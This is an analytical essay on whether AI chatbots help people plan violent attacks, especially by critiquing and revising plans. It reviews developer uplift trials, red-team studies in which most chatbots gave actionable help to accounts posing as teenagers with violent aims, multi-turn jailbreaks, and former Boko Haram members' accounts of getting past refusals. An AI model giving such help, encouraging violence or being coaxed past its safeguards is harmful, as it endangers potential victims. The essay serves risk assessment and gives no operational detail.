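Graders and expert testers in Anthropic's trials often commented on how well Claude criticised their ideas, although the trials were not designed to test critique loops. Their comments on Mythos Preview were mostly unfavourable. Ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a hypothetical biological catastrophe with its help, with no comparison group. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. They noted that Claude sometimes developed a user's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. In terms of the fault equation, such a critic may remove many small faults but miss a fatal one.

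Experts got further in a separate exercise, in which more than a dozen specialists tried to develop plans with Mythos Preview. Most of them went back and forth with it until they judged that only narrow gaps remained, though closing those gaps still took substantial outside expertise. The experts could supply the criticism that the model did not, so their success is better evidence that it speeds up people who already know the subject than that it can correct a beginner's plan. Several testers thought Claude helped most in fields where they knew least, but one of them warned that this might be partly because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field.

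In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with new kinds of weapons, but called this a much less clear decision than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though this is little evidence of how much the model would help a lone beginner.

Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, seems to be a somewhat better critic. Scientifically trained fellows at Anthropic who tested it said it challenged weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad ones. Their plans were still only marginally feasible, and they had to draw on their own knowledge to ask useful questions. According to Anthropic, testers also found that the model's first plans were optimistic and that it dismissed real obstacles, but that it readily revised the plans when challenged.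 Users who knew how to challenge it caught its errors more often, while others kept them in their plans. Results also depended heavily on the user among the small-business owners in Kenya.

The same system card describes a harmless planning exercise that gives a more favourable picture of what non-specialists can do. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to develop a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the others', and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists did notice a trade-off between two parts of the plan that Claude had not flagged. Since every team had access to Claude, the exercise can't show how much Claude helped.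 It does suggest that a model can narrow the gap between specialists and other trained biologists, though that is very different from helping someone with no training.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results for Mythos 5.2, the newest model, from Anthropic's November system card. Teams wrote reports on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. These subjects suggest research tasks rather than attacks. On one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and on the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model evidently saves a lot of time, which is a kind of uplift, but participants' belief that they needed it does not show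 whether the result would work.

Anthropic's groups are small, and some of its recent exercises lack a comparison group. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusions on chemical and biological risk, urges the company to run more tests with people and to work with third parties on independent assessments. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher threshold, but doubts that Anthropic's methods would give warning before a model crossed it.

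### Amazon's test of writing and revising

The July 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues is far larger than any of these and covers all four weapon classes. According to their own comparison of trials since 2023, it is also the only one that fully separates help with writing a plan from help with revising one. They invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. Participants had to be beginners with some relevant education, typically at least one college course but no completed degree in the subject. The nuclear field had no minimum. The paper gives 527 as the number of usable "red teams" in one place and as the number of participants in another, while its published group sizes add up to 531. The difference is too small to affect the results.

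Participants worked in one of three groups:

| Group | Day 1 (six hours) | Day 2 (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote a plan with internet search | Revised the same plan with the model |
| B | Wrote a plan with internet search | Did not take part |
| C | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

The two estimates of uplift come from different comparisons:

generative uplift = C's average − average of all plans by A and B on day 1

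revisionist uplift = A's average on day 2 − A's average on day 1

A pool of 67 experts marked the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model, and staff removed any phrases that would have revealed this. At least two technical experts and two operational experts marked each plan. If their marks were far apart, another expert also marked it. The experts scored qualities such as accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated chances of success from 0 to 100%.

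When marking one part of a plan, the experts had to assume that all the earlier parts had succeeded. This keeps one early mistake from lowering every later mark, but it also hides problems between parts, like the charity run whose start time came before the first bus. Critique of a whole plan should be good at catching these problems, but in the Amazon study they would show up only in the experts' ratings of the whole plan.

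Gupta and colleagues fixed their decision rule in advance. They would conclude that there was material uplift if, on at least one measure, generative and revisionist uplift were each statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scale. The 10% minimum prevents a tiny but statistically reliable gain in a large study from counting as material. They also made the significance test stricter to allow for the number of measures, because checking 20 measures at the usual 5% level should produce about one false positive. On RAND's scale from 1 to 9, a 10% gain would be 0.8 points, slightly less than RAND's experiment could reliably detect.

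Only the radiological field met the rule, and the clearest gains there were in technical scores for plans that people wrote from scratch with the model. The biological and nuclear fields showed no material uplift. In the chemical field, plans that people revised with the model improved on operational measures but showed no technical uplift.

The model often gave expert-level instruction without producing material uplift. Its instruction met the standard of a teacher with a PhD in 69% of the chemical cases that experts rated and 68% of the radiological cases. All four fields exceeded the paper's 10% threshold for concern. The chemical and radiological fields would have looked about equal in a test of answer quality alone, but they differed when the model was compared with internet search.

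Another of the study's criteria, whether model-assisted plans seem reliable enough to work, needs to be interpreted more cautiously. It compares experts' estimates with the share of past plots that got as far as using a weapon. That threshold was 7% for radiological plots (three of 42 known cases) and 55% for chemical ones, so an estimate of 23% passed in the radiological field but would have fallen far short in the chemical field. The criterion also has no comparison group, so it does not measure uplift.

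The biological result differs from what Anthropic found for Opus 4 a year earlier, but the studies used different models, participants and marking methods. Anthropic's participants had up to two days, and Deloitte checked their plans for key steps. Amazon's participants had six hours, and experts judged how well each part of their plans would work. A model could easily help people cover more steps without making experts think the plan was much more likely to succeed, so the two results shouldn't be used to rank the companies' models.

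After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model further against the problems it had found and updated its content filters. When it retested the changed model, uplift no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper gives no scores for the retest, so the size of the drop is unclear. Such training and filters mainly limit which requests a model answers, and the underlying ability may well remain.

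### What one revision session can show

Group A comes closest to a critique loop, because its members started with a finished draft and went back to it with a model. But nobody revised a plan without the model. The change from day 1 to day 2 therefore combines two effects:

change in score = effect of the model + effect of four more hours and a second look

The school fair example could separate the two because one group revised with only a search engine. Amazon had no such group, and Gupta and colleagues do not list its absence as a limitation.

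The missing group matters most for results that show an improvement. Extra time usually improves a plan, so the revisionist estimate is probably too high. If a field shows no improvement despite the extra time, the model probably didn't help much with revision, unless people got tired or bored on the second day and made their plans worse. If a field does show an improvement, the extra hours might explain some or all of it. This doubt applies to the operational gains in the chemical field, which are the study's most direct sign that revising with a model makes an attack plan better.

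The extra time also complicates the finding that generative and revisionist uplift moved in opposite directions in at least one field. If people wrote better plans with the model but made existing plans worse when they revised with it, the revision did harm despite the extra time, which would be fairly strong evidence against premise 2 in that field. If they instead wrote worse plans with the model but improved existing ones, the extra time could explain the improvement, and the model might not have helped with either task. The contrast therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is better at one task than the other.

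In three of the four fields, operational experts rated the revised plans seven to 11 percentage points more likely to succeed in delivering a weapon than the plans group C wrote from scratch. In the fourth, they rated the two sets the same. Technical experts saw almost no difference in three fields, but in the radiological field they rated the revised plans much lower, at 17% compared with 28%. Perhaps people who had already committed to a weak draft kept its technical errors, while those who began with the model avoided them. That would seriously limit how well critique can rescue a bad plan. But this explanation is only a guess, because the averages are for different people and the revisers had ten hours in total while the others had six.

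The decision rule also makes the study less sensitive to the risk from critique loops. Because a gain has to appear in both writing and revising, a model that didn't help write new plans would not count as providing material uplift, however much it improved existing ones. The rule suits a developer who wants strong confirmation before declaring a model dangerous, but it is a poor fit for premise 2, which is only about revision. The revisionist results, taken separately, are better evidence on that premise than the verdict for each field.

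It is also unclear how much critique took place. Across the study, participants had 6,829 conversations with the model, containing 27,766 prompts and responses. That is about 19 conversations for each model-assisted plan and four messages per conversation, or two exchanges if prompts and responses count separately. Some conversations must have been much longer, and people could carry a draft from one to the next. Still, the averages suggest a series of short questions more than sustained criticism of a whole plan. The participants' task was to revise with the model's help, and they could do that by asking for missing facts or new text without asking what was wrong with their plan.

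A single session also can't show the effect of repeated revision. Marks from only two points in time aren't enough to tell whether a plan has levelled off or would get better or worse with further revision.

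## Whether chatbots help users who describe violent aims

Anthropic's planning trials measured ability, so evidence for premise 3 has to come from tests of models as released to the public. In two outside tests published in 2026, chatbots gave a good deal of help with violent requests, while developers often report safe answers nearly every time in their own tests. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. But neither outside test had a model criticise a plan and then its revision, so the evidence on critique loops is indirect.

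### Ten chatbots and an invented teenager

In November and December 2025, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, opened accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. They tried 18 scenarios, including school attacks, assassinations and bombings, on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that each chat had four messages, two that hinted at a violent motive and two that asked for help, and that the researchers ran every chat twice. That would account for the 720 scored answers (10 chatbots × 18 scenarios × 2 runs × 2 requests for help), or 72 per chatbot.

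The resulting report, *Killer Apps* (March 2026), classed about 75% of the answers as "actionable assistance" and found that 12% discouraged violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its answers and Meta AI in 97%. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that ChatGPT helped in 61%. Only My AI and Claude refused more than half the time, with Claude refusing in 49 of its 72 answers.

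Claude gave most of the answers that discouraged violence. It did so in 76% of its answers, or about 55, while the average for all ten chatbots was 12%, or about 86 answers in total. The other nine therefore discouraged violence in about 31 of their 648 answers, or 5%. Character.AI, which lets users chat with fictional characters, actively encouraged violence in seven cases, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

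Meta and Microsoft replied that they had made fixes, and Google and OpenAI said that newer models had replaced the ones in the test. OpenAI also called the method "flawed and misleading". Character.AI pointed to the disclaimers on its service. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) quotes Google as saying that its current model gave no "actionable" information beyond what people can find "in a library or on the open web".

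Google's last point is about uplift, or whether the chatbots left anyone better equipped. The study doesn't show this because it did not compare them with a search engine. It does measure the chatbots' willingness to help, and its findings on that are harder to dismiss. Several requests were for public facts, such as a map, which a chatbot could reasonably give to most people. Those answers count as failures only because of the two messages before them. Some other answers, including a few printed in the press, would be alarming whoever had asked.

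The sample is small. With 72 answers per chatbot, the 61% for ChatGPT has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and probably more, because the answers came from the same 18 scenarios. But the gap between Claude and Perplexity is much too wide to be due to chance. The marking also seems to have been careful. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, in which dpsorg describes a benchmark in development that scores whole conversations, credits *Killer Apps* with extensive expert validation and human annotation.

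Imran Ahmed, the Center's chief executive, concluded more broadly that a user can go from a vague impulse to a "more detailed, actionable plan" within minutes. The study offers little evidence for this, because the researchers scored separate answers, not plans. Ahmed also called the risk "entirely preventable" and cited Claude as proof, although Claude did not refuse in 23 of its 72 answers. Claude's results do show that, with the technology of late 2025, a company could do far better than Perplexity or Meta AI did.

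### Twenty-seven models, one question at a time

In July, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) announced a benchmark covering 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Adam Hadley, who directs the benchmark, describes its design in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), the organisation's article for the Combating Terrorism Center. The team listed 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them, using only English text. Each request got one answer, with no follow-up.

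The nearly 2,500 answers average about 92 per model. The team also varied the stated purpose in three ways, so each model gave, on average, little more than one answer for each combination of use and purpose. The overall percentages are therefore much more reliable than any comparison of two models on one subject.

The models fully refused in 57% of cases. In another 15%, the answer opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user asked for, which Hadley calls "hedged compliance". A grader who read only the opening lines would have counted 72% of answers as refusals. Around a third of all answers, or about three-quarters of those that were not full refusals, gave usable help beyond what a web search would give.

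Compliance depended on the user's stated purpose and was lowest, at 17%, when that purpose was openly harmful. Two models stripped of their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model gave the same number of answers, leaving those two out would raise the full-refusal rate from 57% to about 61%.

To judge usefulness, the team used AI to run equivalent web searches, put together what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the chatbots' answers. This compares one text with another, whereas Amazon's trial compared the plans that people wrote and found that expert-level instruction in the chemical field did not bring technical uplift. The benchmark's "third" is therefore the share of answers that contained more than a search would find, and the share of attackers who would do better because of those answers could be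 much smaller.

Hadley also reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Nine of them gave technically accurate, usable detail. That is a serious finding about those models, but the number of models that fail at least once will rise as testers ask more questions, so these counts aren't comparable with those from tests of a different size.

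The 17% for openly harmful requests is much lower than the 75% in the CNN study, but the two studies used different models and marked responses differently. The benchmark also put the harmful purpose and the request in the same message, whereas in the CNN chats the motive appeared in earlier messages and the request itself could look ordinary. Chatbots may have been better at refusing someone who announced a violent purpose than at connecting a request with something the user had said two messages earlier. Neither study tested this directly.

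Refusals also varied with the subject. Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons. They complied with about two-thirds of requests in a group of uses that includes planning, the benchmark's closest use to critique. Hadley attributes this to developers building safeguards around the questions they expected. That seems plausible, and it would weaken premise 3, because "what is wrong with this plan?" is an ordinary question that contains no alarming words itself.

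Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with MiniMax from China close behind. Hadley concludes that the safer models cannot be told from the less safe ones by whether they are open or closed. That holds for the models as their developers released them, though only four were closed. The test measures useful answers, so a model can also rank as safe because it is too weak to give them. Hadley therefore recommends measuring willingness and uplift separately.

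### What developers measure

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, quoted in CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), lists violent attack planning as one of the priorities of its red teaming. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 9,000 hours on this red teaming. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports scores for attack planning requests that combine text and images, on a scale where 1 means that every answer was safe. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 1.000 and the October version scored 0.995.

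A test that models nearly always pass can't show whether they are improving. OpenAI decided that its older standard tests had reached that point, and built new ones around difficult conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the share of answers that stayed within the company's rules:

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
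|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.979 |
| Violence | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 |

According to OpenAI, most of the declines across its categories are small enough to be due to chance. It also warns that error rates on deliberately hard cases do not represent ordinary use. Still, about 15% of the hard cases in the violence category ended with an answer that OpenAI's own policy forbids. In the same card, OpenAI drops the separate image test for attack planning because, it says, the broader categories cover it, so attack planning no longer has its own image-test score. OpenAI kept the hard test set for GPT-5.6.

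The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) are closer to a critique loop. They include conversations about violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's aim, though the conversation as a whole can. OpenAI ran these tests on the model both without the safeguards it adds in its products and with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. It reports significant gains with safety context on every test set.

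OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra also responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when someone asks it to act as an agent and help plan a violent attack. OpenAI can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply tighter limits on dangerous activities and age-restricted goods when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, so the teenage accounts in the CNN study would now face stricter rules.

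Newer models do not always handle harmful requests better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. These results cover Anthropic's whole usage policy, so they may not hold for violence in particular.

### How both sets of results can be accurate

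Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of failure. OpenAI counts an answer as a failure if its policy forbids the content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted practical help to a user who had hinted at violence as a failure. An answer that gives a shop's opening hours could pass OpenAI's test and fail the Center's.

The choice of requests matters at least as much. OpenAI estimated from a sample of ordinary traffic that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses would break its rules on harassment. On OpenAI's hard test cases for harassment, 17.8% did. The second rate is more than 300 times the first, for the same model and category of harm, because hardly anyone in ordinary traffic asks for help with harassment. Predicting how a chatbot will respond to users with violent aims requires a test made up of such users, and neither figure comes from one.

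Testers also reach the models in different ways. The CNN researchers used consumer products, which include each company's added instructions and filters. OpenAI ran its main tests on the model without those layers, so one would expect the products to do better than the published scores. Anthropic found this effect with Claude Opus 5, which handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it has safety instructions, than through direct access for software developers. A similar effect may explain why My AI, which Gizmodo describes as a mere wrapper around ChatGPT, refused more than half the time while ChatGPT usually helped. Since the CNN researchers tested the consumer version of ChatGPT, missing safeguards can't explain why it did worse in their study than in OpenAI's own tests. Different requests and a different standard of failure are more likely reasons.

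Testers can reach different conclusions about the same model within days. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Microsoft said its red team had found that the model had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. Within five days, SPLX, an AI red-teaming company, had run more than 1,000 simulated attacks on the default version and scored it 13.6% for safety. The score improved substantially when SPLX added instructions to the model. OpenAI responded that it had used StrongReject, an academic benchmark. It replaced that benchmark with a harder multi-turn test before releasing GPT-5.4.

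High average scores also leave room for failure when someone keeps trying. Suppose a model gives a safe answer 98% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. Then:

chance that all n answers are safe = 0.98ⁿ

If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, it has an 82% chance of refusing ten in a row and a 36% chance of refusing 50. OpenAI now reports its multi-turn test results in roughly this way, counting a model as passing only if it withstands every attack within a set number of attempts. A company could truthfully publish the 98% figure even though an outsider who tried 50 times would probably get at least one harmful answer.

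### From one answer to many rounds

Hadley calls every figure in the benchmark a lower bound. Ordinary users rephrase a request or press on after a refusal, and the benchmark allowed neither, so real attackers should get more help than the testers did. This argument works well for someone who needs one useful answer, but less well for someone who needs a model's help through several revisions. If r is the chance that any one answer is useful, and the answers are independent, then over n requests:

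chance of at least one useful answer = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

chance that every answer is useful = rⁿ

If r is one third and a user makes five requests, the chance of at least one useful answer is 87%, and the chance that all five are useful is 0.4%. The chance of sustaining a critique loop lies between these figures, because the user needs repeated help but can continue after a few refusals. The answers are also not really independent. A model that accepts an innocent explanation in the first round may keep accepting it, so a third of users could get help in every round and the rest in none. A single-turn test can't distinguish these possibilities.

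Tech Against Terrorism also cites the small number of uses it tested as one reason its result is a minimum estimate. That doesn't follow, because models might refuse the untested uses more or less often than the 26 in the pilot.

A longer conversation could also reduce the help a user gets, by making the purpose easier to recognise. In the CNN study, Claude refused a question about where to shop because of "the clear pattern of your questions", and it went through the earlier messages one by one. The question would have looked harmless alone, so a single-turn test might have recorded an answer and overstated the help available for this request. But the earlier messages reduce help only if the model or a monitoring system takes account of them. Eight of the other chatbots had the same kind of history and still helped in more than half of their answers.

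In its reply to the study, Meta said it was working on its AI's ability to understand intent when individual messages appear benign, and OpenAI's gains with GPT-6 Astra suggest that developers can train models to do this. However, NeuralTrust, a security firm, reported in August 2025 that it had got GPT-5 to produce harmful output over several messages, none of them explicitly malicious. Developers have improved their multi-turn tests since then, so that result may be weak evidence about current models.

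Asking a chatbot to critique an attack plan may reveal more about the user's purpose than asking it for a fact. An attacker who wants detailed criticism has to show the model much of the plan, and a draft too vague to arouse suspicion will get vague advice. On a closed model with good safeguards, this could make critique harder to obtain than scattered facts. Having to reveal the plan offers no protection if the model has lost its safety training, because recognising a violent purpose then has little effect on its response.

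Hadley also argues that a model could help a user with violent aims even if no single answer is dangerous. Over a long exchange, it might correct a misunderstanding or remove a doubt, and many small contributions could add up. This is close to the worry about critique loops. The benchmark provides no evidence for or against Hadley's argument, and single-turn scores are a poor substitute, since with Mythos 5.1 they slipped while the multi-turn results held steady.

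### What official reviews cover

Governments have focused on other dangers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed US agencies to adopt a framework for voluntary reviews of AI models before release and to develop a classified benchmark of the models' cyber capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact point for testing commercial AI, has agreements with the leading developers that cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Hadley objects that these reviews are based on a mere assumption that terrorist misuse will fall into one of those categories.

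*Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) found much the same pattern elsewhere. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks, but not terrorism. The UK's AI Security Institute tests for criminal misuse without naming terrorism either. A proposed US law would require annual reports to Congress for six years on terrorists' use of AI, but place no duties on the companies that build the models.

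The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to manage severe risks also lack a separate category for terrorism, though OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The experiments on attack plans have the same imbalance.

Developers test for extremist content. GPT-5.5's card includes a score for it, and Anthropic covered extremism in its red teaming of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though Heath points out that neither company's card defines the term. Researchers had also studied the problem before July. Heath cites a 2024 West Point study that analysed 2,250 requests on five platforms, and a 2025 benchmark called XGuard with 3,840 prompts. Both found that safeguards failed at meaningful rates. Whether Tech Against Terrorism built the first benchmark specifically for terrorist misuse, as it claims, therefore depends on how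 narrowly such a benchmark is defined. But the academic projects were not repeated regularly, so they can't track whether each new model is better or worse than the last.

One reason for the official priorities is that a successful biological attack could kill far more people than an ordinary one. Another is that some terrorism researchers think AI will make terrorists somewhat more efficient without transforming what they do. Hadley and Heath also have a professional interest in more testing. Tech Against Terrorism offers to work with developers on it, while Heath runs an AI safety start-up and consults as a red teamer for OpenAI and Anthropic. But anyone can check their account against the frameworks. If a new model were much better at criticising plans for attacks with ordinary weapons, that improvement alone would probably not cross any of the developers' thresholds for severe risk, and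 none of the official reviews Hadley and Heath describe would require anyone to measure it.

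## How armed groups and lone attackers have used chatbots

The best evidence that real attackers have used AI to find faults and make changes comes from a 2026 study of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in Nigeria. The study relies on former members' memories. Police and researchers have also linked chatbots to a growing number of attacks by individuals, but public accounts rarely show that a chatbot criticised anyone's plan.

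A chatbot can help attackers in at least five ways: it can look up facts, draft text, encourage them, criticise a plan, or help them review an attack afterwards. Only criticism and review are evidence of a critique loop, because the other three don't require the chatbot to judge the plan. Even criticism is evidence of only one round of feedback, unless the attacker changed the plan and asked again.

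### Jonathan Hall's assessment in 2025

Jonathan Hall, a barrister, was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026. The reviewer examines how terrorism laws work and reports on them to Parliament. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) considered seven kinds of harm terrorists might cause with generative AI. He thought the hardest legal problem was chatbots drawing people into extremism, and that existing law covered using AI to help with attacks.

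Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* quotes Hall on attack planning. He accepted that a chatbot could make complicated instructions easier to follow and take the place of a human specialist. But he expected the gains to be "incremental rather than dramatic", and to matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups. The phrase "purely theoretical" comes from his argument that there was no basis for changing the law to deal with uses nobody had yet seen. He added that the absence of AI-enabled attacks could suggest "the whole issue is overblown".

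When Hall (2026) wrote *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, he knew of only one case in the world in which a chatbot seemed to have discussed planning an attack. That was probably a fair summary at the time. Hall normally sends the government a draft each November, and if he kept to that timetable, he finished this one weeks before a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025. By December 2025, *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) listed five plots and attacks from that year alone in which extremists had consulted AI.

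Hall's legal analysis also suggests why court cases may reveal little about the kind of help an attacker received. Under UK law, anyone who uses a chatbot intending to commit terrorism already commits an offence of preparation. Prosecutors have to prove that intention, but not that the chatbot's answers were any good or that it criticised a plan rather than looked up an address.

### Boko Haram's AI units

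Until last summer, researchers had mostly seen armed groups use AI for propaganda. In June 2025, GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described African groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated (GNET, 2025). It gave the example of Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), one of Boko Haram's two main factions, which used AI to edit videos and written messages. This is help with drafting, so it isn't evidence about whether armed groups use AI to critique attack plans.

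Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a very different account on 10 July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members of ISWAP and its rival, Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS). ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes, says they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. The interviewees said the factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

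The former members said both factions had set up specialist AI units behind the front line, which put questions to the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other users. The units also managed devices, accounts and paid subscriptions, with help from contacts abroad linked to Islamic State. Lower-ranking fighters, they said, generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they sent questions up to a commander or the unit and got answers back.

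Outsiders provided much of the training. Former ISWAP members recalled foreign operatives visiting repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders. About 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts, gave practical lessons and later helped with problems. Former JAS members said they had learned through different jihadist contacts. Juelich concludes that knowledge of AI is spreading between armed groups in the same ways that weapons skills have long spread.

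In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich says the factions have "really institutionalised" AI. This matters for a critique loop because a dedicated unit can keep working on a problem after any one member leaves. It can also comment on plans that other people have made, which is why the UK Ministry of Defence prefers a separate team of critics. A unit that only relayed answers would lose much of that benefit, and passing questions up and down a chain of command could strip out details that a critic needs.

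In most experiments on attack plans, participants used a model for hours or days, and few had similar continuing support. Tests on untrained individuals may therefore understate what an organised group can get from the same chatbot. They could also overstate it, since university-educated volunteers with good internet connections have advantages that fighters in a camp may lack.

The study is also evidence for premise 3, that models help people with violent aims. Former members said the chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons and attack planning, but that trained users could often get help anyway. Some requests were for general information with peaceful uses, while others were plainly the kind that safeguards are meant to block. HSToday's account does not break the answers down by chatbot, so it can't be used to rank the six tools. Juelich did not test whether the same approaches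 would work against the latest safeguards.

### Help before, during and after operations

Former members described using AI at every stage of an operation. The table sorts their accounts by the kind of help involved.

| Stage | Use that former members described | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Answering technical questions, solving problems with equipment, planning | Mostly looking up facts, with some criticism of plans or designs |
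| During | Advising on changes to tactics | Criticism of a plan already under way |
| After | Examining what went wrong and suggesting improvements | Review after an attack |

Much of the use before operations seems to have been asking ordinary questions. One former member said that people turned to AI "anytime they did not have a clear understanding of something". A person can ask many such questions without showing the chatbot a plan. Improving an existing design is closer to critique, but the published descriptions don't show whether users sought several rounds of feedback or asked once and accepted the answer.

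Advice during an operation is harder to classify. Commanders asking how to adjust would presumably have had to tell the chatbot what was happening, which would make the exchange a fast form of outcome feedback. But if they asked only a general question about tactics, they would be looking up facts.

Review after an attack is the clearest documented case of outcome feedback, because the information comes from a real event. The attack can reveal a problem that nobody thought to mention beforehand, and the group can then describe it to the chatbot.

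A group that works this way has a complete feedback loop, in which it acts, sees the result, asks a chatbot to explain it and applies the advice to its next operation. Commanders can then see whether that operation goes better, so they should eventually stop trusting a chatbot that gives plausible but useless advice.

One former fighter in the study recalled an operation in which the group lost many of its own members, and said that AI later helped the group change how it deployed people. This account doesn't show that the group needed a chatbot's advice to make the change. Heavy losses give any group a strong reason to rethink how it operates, and armed groups reviewed their operations long before chatbots existed. The gain from AI is only what it added to the review the group would have held anyway.

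A group can also draw the wrong lessons from outcomes, because it knows what happened to its own people but may not know why the other side acted as it did, and a chatbot has only the group's account. If an operation failed because of bad luck, a confident explanation from the chatbot might lead commanders to abandon a sound method. An improvement for the group does not always mean more victims, since an operation in which fewer attackers die is a success for the group even if it kills no more people than the last one.

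Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). If the advice is good, criticism of a plan before it is carried out can spare a group some dangerous mistakes. The fighter's account doesn't show that the advice was good, because users can misjudge how much a chatbot has helped them, as one of RAND's teams did.

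### How much weight the interviews can bear

Juelich had unusual access to people who knew about the group. In *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she says she has worked on the subject for almost a decade and that getting people to talk still takes a lot of trust. Her study records things that researchers could not have learned from propaganda, because groups publish their videos but keep their planning private. GNET's description of ISWAP in 2025 and Juelich's findings may both be accurate about what their methods could reveal.

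The agreement between the factions is the best internal check on the findings. ISWAP and JAS are rivals and got their training through different contacts, yet former members of both described specialist units, restricted access and outside teachers. Two groups of former members are unlikely to have invented the same arrangements, so the existence of the units is more believable than any one person's story about what AI achieved.

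These accounts rely on memory, however. The 57 interviews came from 27 people, so they are not 57 independent accounts. Former fighters may misremember, exaggerate or repeat what others told them, and since the factions restricted access to the tools, some may never have used a chatbot there themselves. The group's enthusiasm for AI could also lead them to credit it with successes that had other causes. One former commander told Juelich, "God has helped us, and so will AI."

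The study also had no comparison group of similar units fighting without AI over the same period, and it does not measure how much AI improved the factions' capabilities. Nor does it claim that AI made possible any attack that the group could not otherwise have carried out. Former members described practical gains in weapons and coordination, but it is unclear from their accounts how much of this came from AI and how much from more experience, better equipment or the visiting foreign trainers, who may well have taught other things too.

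The factions kept paying for AI, which is weak evidence that it helped. Groups with little money and few people are less likely to maintain a special unit for years if it is useless. But organisations of all kinds keep buying tools that do little for them, and small-business owners in the Kenyan experiment used an AI assistant that brought no detectable benefit on average. Continued use shows that commanders thought the tools were worth having.

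Sources disagree on when the interviews took place, which affects how well the findings apply to current chatbots. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026. Former members described training that continued into 2025, so at least some of the interviews must have taken place that year or later. Small Wars Journal may have given the dates of the events described in the interviews rather than the dates of the interviews themselves.

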